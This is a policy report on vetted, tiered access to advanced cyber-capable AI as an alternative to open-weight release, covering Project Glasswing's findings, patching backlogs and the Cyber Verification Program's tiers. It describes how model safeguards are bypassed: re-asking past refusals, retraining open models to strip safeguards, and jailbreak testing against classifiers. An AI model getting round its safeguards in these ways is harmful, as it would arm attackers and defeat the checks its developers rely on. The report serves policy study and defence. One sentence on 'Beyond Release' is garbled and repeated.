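# Vetted and tiered access to advanced AI for defenders as an alternative to open release

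## What vetted access is and how it differs from open release

Under vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, an AI developer keeps its strongest model on its own servers and lets users it has checked do more with it than the public can. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both run such schemes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic runs another for the life sciences. The main alternative is open release, in which the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. Either route can give advanced AI to defenders, meaning anyone who works to prevent or repair harm, such as a bank's security team, a volunteer who maintains free software or a laboratory that makes vaccines. The routes differ in who else gets the model and how much control the developer keeps afterwards.

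An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models but keep those of closed models to themselves. Customers use a closed model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back.

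Developers also train models to refuse risky requests and use classifiers, separate AI systems that scan the traffic and stop such requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company put the share of sessions affected below 5% and acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests. On the same day, it gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, describes the same arrangement, with one model available to everybody under strong filters and to approved organisations under fewer. Approved applicants get fewer filters, but the developer still keeps the weights.

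Vetting exists because filters that look only at the text of a request cannot tell defenders from attackers. Much of what a strong model can do is dual use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. For example, the owner of an online shop might ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", wanting to fix any flaws that would let an outsider break in. An intruder who has stolen the code could send the same request, and the correct answer would be the same. The two differ in who they are, whether they own the code and what they intend to do with the answer, but the request contains none of this information. The filter therefore has to refuse both or serve both, whereas a developer that has checked the shop owner beforehand can serve only the owner.

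### From public weights to no release

Developers have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes seven. The seven levels differ in what the user receives, such as a chat window, an API, the weights, or the training data and code. For dual-use capabilities, who the user is matters just as much. Considering both what users receive and who they are gives six options.

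| Option | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw it | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Nobody, across all copies | Nobody | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Weights for approved people only | Each recipient; the developer has no direct view | The developer in part, for instance with a licence key that expires | Each recipient |
| General access with safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer; customers only in ways it allows |
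| Vetted access | The developer | The developer, for one user or for all | The developer, which relaxes some safeguards for the user |
| Output-only access | The developer and the company whose product runs the model | The developer | The developer; the user cannot even instruct the model |
| No release | The developer's own staff | There is nothing to withdraw | The developer |

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Hosting sites such as GitHub can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but a motivated person can find another copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since the framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself.

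Developers also lose a model's safeguards when they release it openly. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. People can also remove refusals more permanently by retraining the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

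Developer control also has drawbacks for defenders, however. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their launch and restored them only weeks later. The suspension would not have affected a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines. Monitoring also raises a confidentiality concern, because Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, and a security team may not want a description of its unrepaired flaws stored on someone else's servers. Tse and colleagues count these freedoms among the benefits of open weights, which let defenders inspect and adapt the model, run it on their own infrastructure and depend less on a handful of closed providers.

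Releasing weights only to approved people is an awkward compromise, because any recipient can pass the file on. Output-only access gives the user less than an ordinary customer of a closed model gets. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, when a user can try to steer the model towards harm. A repair tool can run Mythos in the background and give its user a list of suggested patches, and the user has no way to ask for an exploit, which is working code that attacks a flaw. This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a list of flaws in a program is useful to anyone who attacks that program. The remaining risk depends largely on whether the customer really owns the code.

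### Structured access

The idea predates the schemes of 2026. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a University of Oxford paper, argued that AI developers had focused too narrowly on which pieces of their research to publish and which to withhold. A model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

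Vetted access requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Use controls offer little protection on their own, because a user who has the model's weights can remove its trained refusals with further training.

Shevlane argues that publishing only the safe parts of a technology works for facts but not for know-how. A government can reveal how many warheads it has and keep other facts secret, but somebody with partial knowledge of a dual-use technology knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft's researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code, which produces the text. Users could get no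 text from the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

Shevlane's early example of a better approach was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through a web page and an API. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor traffic and cut off users. Shevlane also foresaw that developers could offer different tiers of access to different types of users, and the vetted schemes of 2026 are built on that idea.

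The obvious objection to vetted access is that it concentrates power in companies with products to sell. Shevlane had two replies. The first is that open release spreads less power than people think. It lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and the main winners may be those who were already strong. Selling handcuffs to the public, for example, does not spread the power of arrest, because only the police may lawfully use them for that. The second reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets access to what. The answer to the objection depends mostly on this second reply, which describes a possible arrangement. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing, the scheme that gave selected firms its strongest model in April 2026.

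### Differential access

Structured access is mostly about preventing misuse. In *Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 cybersecurity report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Ee and colleagues instead emphasised differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They criticised developers for tending to decide on access by looking at how a capability could go wrong, without asking whether important defenders could safely use it. In their view, refusing everyone favours attackers, who can still use open models just behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own, while defenders will be unprepared because they have had nothing to practise with.

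How selective a developer should be depends on how dangerous the model is. For lower-risk capabilities, the IAPS researchers recommend "promote access", which means publishing the model or encouraging defenders to use it through early access, subsidies and technical help. "Manage access" suits medium-risk capabilities and involves identity checks, tiers and monitoring. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous systems, such as one that would give a poorly equipped hacker the abilities of a state. Even then, the researchers want a few defenders to have access, and they treat limiting a model to its developer and governments as the extreme case. Project Glasswing, with its hand-picked members, looked more like "deny by default" than "manage access".

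They suggest placing a model on the range using a UK government scale that runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). They tell developers to go by the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

Their sample scheme for managed access has three tiers.

| Tier | Who gets in | What they get | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Keystone" defenders: makers of operating systems, security vendors, software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards, even for automating plainly malicious operations | They have the skill to use it and the security to keep thieves out; an attack on them would hurt many others, and states target them |
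| 2 | Smaller security vendors for critical infrastructure, startups, companies that run security for others, independent researchers | Reduced safeguards: they can build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a named target | They have less capacity to adopt new tools and weaker security, they are many and hard to vet, and an attack on them does less damage |
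| 3 | Everyone else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use work | The baseline for users nobody has checked |

An organisation's tier depends on how well it can handle the tool and how much others rely on it. This favours strong organisations, while a water utility or a school, which is a tempting target with little money for security, would land in the lowest tier. The IAPS researchers admit that tiers can widen such gaps. They propose admitting defenders whose work protects others, because when the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, every user of that system benefits, including the school. In another of their schemes, the operator of a very capable model, perhaps a government, keeps the model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences, which effectively gives them output-only access. Tiers are also being adopted in practice. Anthropic's *Project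 Glasswing* (2026) announces a three-tier version of the company's Cyber Verification Program from October 6.

### The case for vetted access

The argument for preferring vetted access to open release rests on five premises.

1. The capability is dual use, so a release to everyone arms attackers as well.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. Developers can tell defenders from attackers.
4. Defenders use their lead time, the period in which they have a capability and attackers do not, to fix things.
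5. Enough defenders are inside the scheme.

The points about dual use and recall are hard to dispute, but keeping a capability closed protects nobody once attackers can download a model that is just as good at it. For this reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already pose. In July 2026 AISI found leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It added that this finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that closed ones had made in April.

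The events of 2026 test whether developers can identify the defenders, whether defenders make their repairs in time, and whether enough defenders get access.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states, set a discouraging precedent for picking out defenders when it added intrusion software to its list of controlled goods in 2013. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts that the rule hindered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders, that the United States declined to implement it as written, and that its scope later shrank to spare benign research. Vetted access ought to work better because it screens people instead of restricting a type of software, but a vetted user can still turn malicious or have their password stolen. The IAPS researchers expect admitted defenders to become valuable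 targets for this reason. Strict checks can also shut out legitimate defenders, since a lone researcher with no employer to vouch for them can look much like an impostor.

Early access helps only if people use the lead time to fix flaws. A model may well find flaws faster than anyone can patch them, leaving defenders with a long list of unpatched flaws that attackers would want to steal. How fast volunteers and companies can check a report, write a patch and get users to install it may matter more than how early they got the model.

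As for reach, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can make the defensive benefit narrow, impossible for outsiders to reproduce and dependent on one vendor's private decisions. Admission is also not the same as use. *Beyond Release* (2025), *Beyond Release* (2025)

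## Project Glasswing and its results

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which started with eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Fortune (2026) had revealed the model's existence in March, and a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public that month described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. In the seven months after the announcement, Glasswing's members reported a very large number of flaws, while the volunteers who repair open-source software fell further behind.

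### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic published three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

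The Linux case best explains the decision to withhold the model. Mythos Preview could find suspicious lines of code and also do the hard work of turning them into an attack, which an intruder would otherwise have to do. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model wrote a working exploit on the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

Anthropic picked those examples itself, so outside tests are better evidence. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may come from Mozilla looking harder.

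In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and described Glasswing as a fantastic publicity move. Mozilla's comparison doesn't settle that dispute, because it involved only Anthropic's models. AISI's result is harder to dismiss, although it concerns carrying out attacks more than finding flaws.

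Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a Mythos-class model. It planned to refine new filters on a less dangerous Opus model and release Mythos-class models once the filters were good enough. It released one of them, Fable 5, in June.

### Members and money

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The other organisations build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

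Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for running the model. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million of this for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which help open-source projects with security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many such projects. At list price, the credits were worth up to 25 times the donations, so most of the support went to finding flaws and very little to the volunteers who would have to deal with the reports.

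Anthropic chose members mainly by how much damage an attack on their software would do. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), it announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code a large number of other organisations rely on. The expansion also added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first members had hardly covered. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

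This follows the IAPS researchers' idea of "keystone" defenders, but it left the programme with only about 200 members. In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. In October the company began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

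Members can also share their findings outside the programme, which Anthropic's rules initially prohibited (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic loosened the rule in May but still required members to leave time for patching and withhold details that would help an attacker. American banks in the programme have shared findings with community and regional banks that have no access to the model, so some small institutions benefit from Glasswing without being members.

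### What the members found

Anthropic reported its first results on May 22. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and judged that the model had a lower false alarm rate than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

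The total was much larger by October 6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, or about a quarter, had a high or critical rating.

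Anthropic based these figures on a survey that only some of the members answered, so it called them a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate depends on what the other members found, and it may be too high if the members with the most to report were also the most likely to answer. Outsiders can't check the 129,000 figure because each member did its own count in its own private code.

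The figures for Glasswing vary enormously because they count different things.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | April to May 22 | Flaws of high or critical severity that members found |
| At least 129,000 | April to July | Verified flaws of any severity, from a survey of some members |
| About 5,500 | April to October | Verified flaws from Anthropic's scanning of open-source software |
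| 37,966 | Up to November 2 | Possible flaws in open-source software, before anyone checks them |
| 6,009 | Up to November 2 | Possible flaws that reviewers confirmed as real, including duplicates |
| 217 | Up to November 2 | Flaws that Anthropic marked as fixed in its public ledger |

The last three figures come from a dashboard and a ledger that Anthropic publishes for its open-source scanning. The 217 fixes and the 129,000 flaws therefore refer to different bodies of software, so comparing them does not show what share of the flaws has been fixed.

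### Why repairs fell behind

AI has made it easier to find suspected flaws in open-source software, but people still do most of the work that follows. The model first produces a candidate, meaning a crash or a suspected flaw. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms then reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The project's maintainer reads the report, decides whether the problem is a real risk and writes a patch. Finally, each user must install the patch to be protected.

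From the beginning, only a small share of the vulnerability candidates had been confirmed, reported and patched. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, the May 22 dashboard listed 23,019 candidates, 1,726 confirmed flaws, 1,596 reports to the maintainers of 281 projects and 97 patches. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes.

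The review backlog has grown since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 candidates by November 2, up from 5,008 on August 26. They reviewed fewer than 1,400 in about ten weeks, while the model added almost 12,000. At that pace, the remaining 31,600 or so would take them more than four years. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

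The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests, because reviewers started with the candidates that looked most severe. They had checked roughly 1,900 by May 22, and the model had rated 1,752 of those as high or critical. Some of the unreviewed candidates will also turn out to be false alarms or duplicates.

Companies that repair their own code patch flaws faster than open-source projects do. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single Firefox version. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, those customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can fix its own program directly, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who must first be notified in confidence. Many Glasswing partners also have Mythos Preview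 write patches for them. People still need to check those patches because, as The Hacker News notes, 1Password and Veracode have both shown that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

Flaws that wait in a queue also lose value to defenders. If other researchers can find a flaw in the meantime, attackers can too. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has followed Glasswing since its launch, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

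Claude also often rates flaws as more severe than the people who review them do. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's own May figures, reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4% of the flaws the model had placed in those categories. A volunteer who sorts reports by Claude's label will therefore treat many less serious flaws as urgent.

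By October, Anthropic was relying less on its own reviewers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand and that human checking remained the bottleneck. The new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, up from 1,129 in May.

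According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described low-severity flaws and nine still awaited a verdict. Someone at curl had to read all 34, though only about a quarter of those with a verdict described real vulnerabilities, none of them serious. curl is a single project, and security researchers have examined its code for years, so others may fare better.

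When Anthropic (2026) launched a longer-term effort called the Cyber Mission on October 8, it acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What outsiders can check

Security researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, to give users time to update before attackers learn the details. Anthropic follows this custom, so outsiders cannot inspect most of the flaws it says it has found. In June, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it.

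Anthropic partly addresses this problem with its ledger, which lists a hash for each finding it covers. A hash is a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but changing a single letter of the report would produce a different hash. When the secrecy period ends, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company wrote the report earlier and hasn't altered it since. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, and on November 2 the ledger covered only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates.

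In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed on November 2, only 15 more than in early September. More than 1,600 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Garrity asked how the company could claim a true positive rate of 94.2% given these figures.

The definition of the true positive rate provides much of the answer. The glossary that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the dashboard defines it as the share of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainer decided not to fix. Two reports of the same real bug can both count as true positives, so duplicates and the rate can rise together. The rate reflects how often the model reports flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how many reports will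 be new to a maintainer and worth fixing, which is what Garrity was asking.

The ledger's count of 217 fixes is also too low. Garrity noticed that the dashboard already listed 421 patches in early September, when the ledger had 202. By November 9, VulnCheck had found 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, that it could attribute to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. In May, Anthropic had explained the low number of patches by saying that it was early in the 90-day window, that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and that its reports were adding to the load on an overworked system.

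The 90-day window has since passed for the early reports, so it no longer explains why so few have known fixes. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, and the dashboard showed 421 patches on August 26, slightly more than 90 days later. Even if all of those patches were for bugs reported by May 22, only about a quarter of the early reports would have a known fix. Silent patches and duplicate reports would raise that share, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has published a count of either for that period.

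VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws (0.45%), one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in the Rejetto HTTP File Server. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it is weak evidence, because a programme that gets flaws repaired before attackers notice them would produce the same low percentage as one that finds flaws no attacker wants. The list also leaves out any flaws that Anthropic and its partners have not yet disclosed.

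The biggest gap in the public record is the members' own software. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, since flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never reach the ledger. The record therefore covers the volunteers, who have the least capacity to make repairs, but not the companies with the most. Project Glasswing may have worked much better for large vendors than the ledger suggests, but apart from cases such as Firefox, where the repairs went into a public product, the evidence is mostly the word of the vendors and Anthropic.

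## How Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program vets applicants

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members itself. Other security workers had to apply to a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which opened in April 2026 and at first covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers. All three include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had previously limited to a small group of organisations.

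### One model behind two sets of filters

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model behind different classifiers, so vetting applicants for Mythos achieves little if unvetted users can get past Fable's classifiers.

Anthropic tested this before the June launch, with the classifiers set to block requests outright instead of handing them to a weaker model. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. An outside partner also asked Fable for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, sometimes using one of 30 published jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards). Fable complied with none of the requests, but the partner sent only single requests, and a determined attacker would spread the work over many. A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress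 towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them all out. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

The public models have broad filters, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as blocking most cyber work. Anyone can still review code for security, look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. Users usually first run into the filters when they want to analyse malware or prove that a flaw is exploitable. According to Park's Korean summary of the October changes, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), Opus 5.5 either refuses such requests or passes them to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 passes the riskier ones to Sonnet 5.

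An approved applicant gets looser cybersecurity filters only. The filters on biology stay in place in every tier.

### From one level to three

Until October the programme had a single level of access, so a bug bounty hunter, who looks for flaws in return for rewards, got the same permissions as a professional team of testers. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the blocked work into two categories. Approved users could do "high-risk dual use" work, which had a legitimate defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw to test it. The programme did not unlock "prohibited use" for anyone, because that category covered work with almost no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

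The October version separates them. The table gives the rules as of early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Red teaming, which appears in two of the tiers, means imitating a real attacker's whole campaign against an organisation, with that organisation's consent.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
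| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Plans | Any paid plan or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
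| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The list was different a month before the change, when an approval email of September 2, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), listed ransomware, mass theft of data, and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers an intruder uses to direct hacked machines) as still off limits. Ransomware presumably now falls under extortion. Command-and-control servers are missing from the new list, perhaps because red teams need them to imitate intruders.

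New applicants to the top tier must list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access and show that they have permission to test critical systems. Glasswing's members moved into the tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic chose most of them because many people depend on their software, so a member may have the most permissive access without ever having shown a need for it.

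### Three applicants

The applicants below are hypothetical. They all begin by signing in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and proving who they are.

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital driving licences, temporary paper documents and employee badges. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but does not keep its own copies. Applicants then describe their security work and attest that they have their tier's controls in place.

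For example, a volunteer who maintains a small open-source file-compression library would need a paid plan or an API account to apply, because the Free plan does not qualify. As an individual, they could apply only for Defense Access. They would show a passport, take a selfie, explain what the library does and declare that they use multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to reply within two days, and once approved, access turns on automatically for Pro and Max subscribers. The maintainer could then ask Mythos whether a reported crash is a real security flaw. They could also look for flaws in other people's projects and report them privately, provided they work independently and not for a client.

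Cost may be the first obstacle, because Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to use Mythos. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, described eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's list of what to prepare for Defense Access doesn't include such a record, so a newcomer should not be rejected just for lacking one. On December 15, Defense Access will start requiring phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys. A nightly script that scans the library with a stored key would then stop working until the maintainer set up short-lived credentials.

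For a skilled maintainer, the most important limit is that individuals cannot get Red Team Access, which is required for writing exploits. Defense Access covers checking that a flaw is real, but the two tasks are hard to separate because a working exploit is often the most convincing proof that a flaw is dangerous. A maintainer who only wants their library checked may be better off with Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, which does not require access to the model.

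A two-year-old penetration-testing firm with four testers and no accreditation would need Red Team Access because it does offensive security work. It would have to apply from an Enterprise or API account, since Team plans only go up to Defense Access.

An established firm needs only one proof in its own name. It can be a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, authority to issue CVE numbers, or a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list. A firm with none of these must supply all of the following:

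- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also attest to the Red Team controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits for the rest of the review.

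A firm with four testers could fail vetting because only one of them is certified, because they use their own laptops, or because a client's contract forbids sharing even a redacted report. Anthropic usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot as evidence. The one-year rule would exclude a firm founded less than a year ago, even if its testers are excellent. The easiest remedy for a capable firm is probably to find and report one security flaw and have it credited to the firm, since credit in a tester's own name does not count. A rejected firm can apply again after seven days.

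Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The firm's main job is testing clients' systems, which needs a second application, and a firm that tests them without applying can lose its place in the programme.

**A power-grid red team.** The last applicant is the in-house attack team of an electricity company. Owning a power grid does not qualify the company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators that Defense Access will suit them. The team's natural first step is Red Team Access. For that it needs:

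- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, a paid bug bounty that has run for a year, or a legal security obligation in its sector
- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- certified testers, published work or a redacted internal report
- the company's entry in its sector's registry

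A team can apply for the top tier by naming the tests that Red Team Access does not allow. Working in that lower tier for a month first lets the team cite actual refusals instead of guessing what would be refused. The review has no deadline, partly because Anthropic conducts it with the US government.

An application can fail before anyone assesses the team's skill. If a company hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead. An October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, which might count against a utility under a hostile government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

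The limit of 25 seats can also be a problem, because every administrator in Claude Console, the dashboard for API customers, counts towards it. A utility with 30 administrators would exceed the limit before adding any testers, and all its workspaces would lose access until the number came down. The ban on physical damage still applies in this tier, so tests that could trip real equipment would probably have to run on a replica.

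### What the checks can establish

The identity check gives good evidence that an applicant is a real person holding their own passport, or that a company exists. Certificates and credit for finding past flaws show skill and a professional history. The security controls make an account harder to steal. With ordinary multi-factor login, an attacker can use a fake website to trick someone into entering a one-time code. Phishing-resistant login ties the proof of identity to the genuine site, so the attacker gets nothing usable. Replacing API keys weekly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but a week is still a long time to have access to a model that can write exploits.

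Console blocks activation of a workspace until settings such as key expiry meet the tier's rules, and it counts the seats. It cannot verify that an employer ran background checks, so the program relies on the applicant's word for requirements like that one.

None of these checks shows what the applicant intends to do. A certified tester can also work for criminals. Anthropic bans requests with stated malicious intent, but this catches only people who state it. Anthropic also relies only on an in-house red team's own confirmation that someone authorises each test.

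An insider is harder to stop than a thief because the insider has a valid login on an approved device. Background checks and seat limits reduce this risk in the upper tiers. Defense Access requires no background checks and has no default limit on users, and on a Team plan everyone in the organisation gets access. Defense Access is less permissive than the upper tiers, but it is likely to have by far the most users, and they get access to Mythos.

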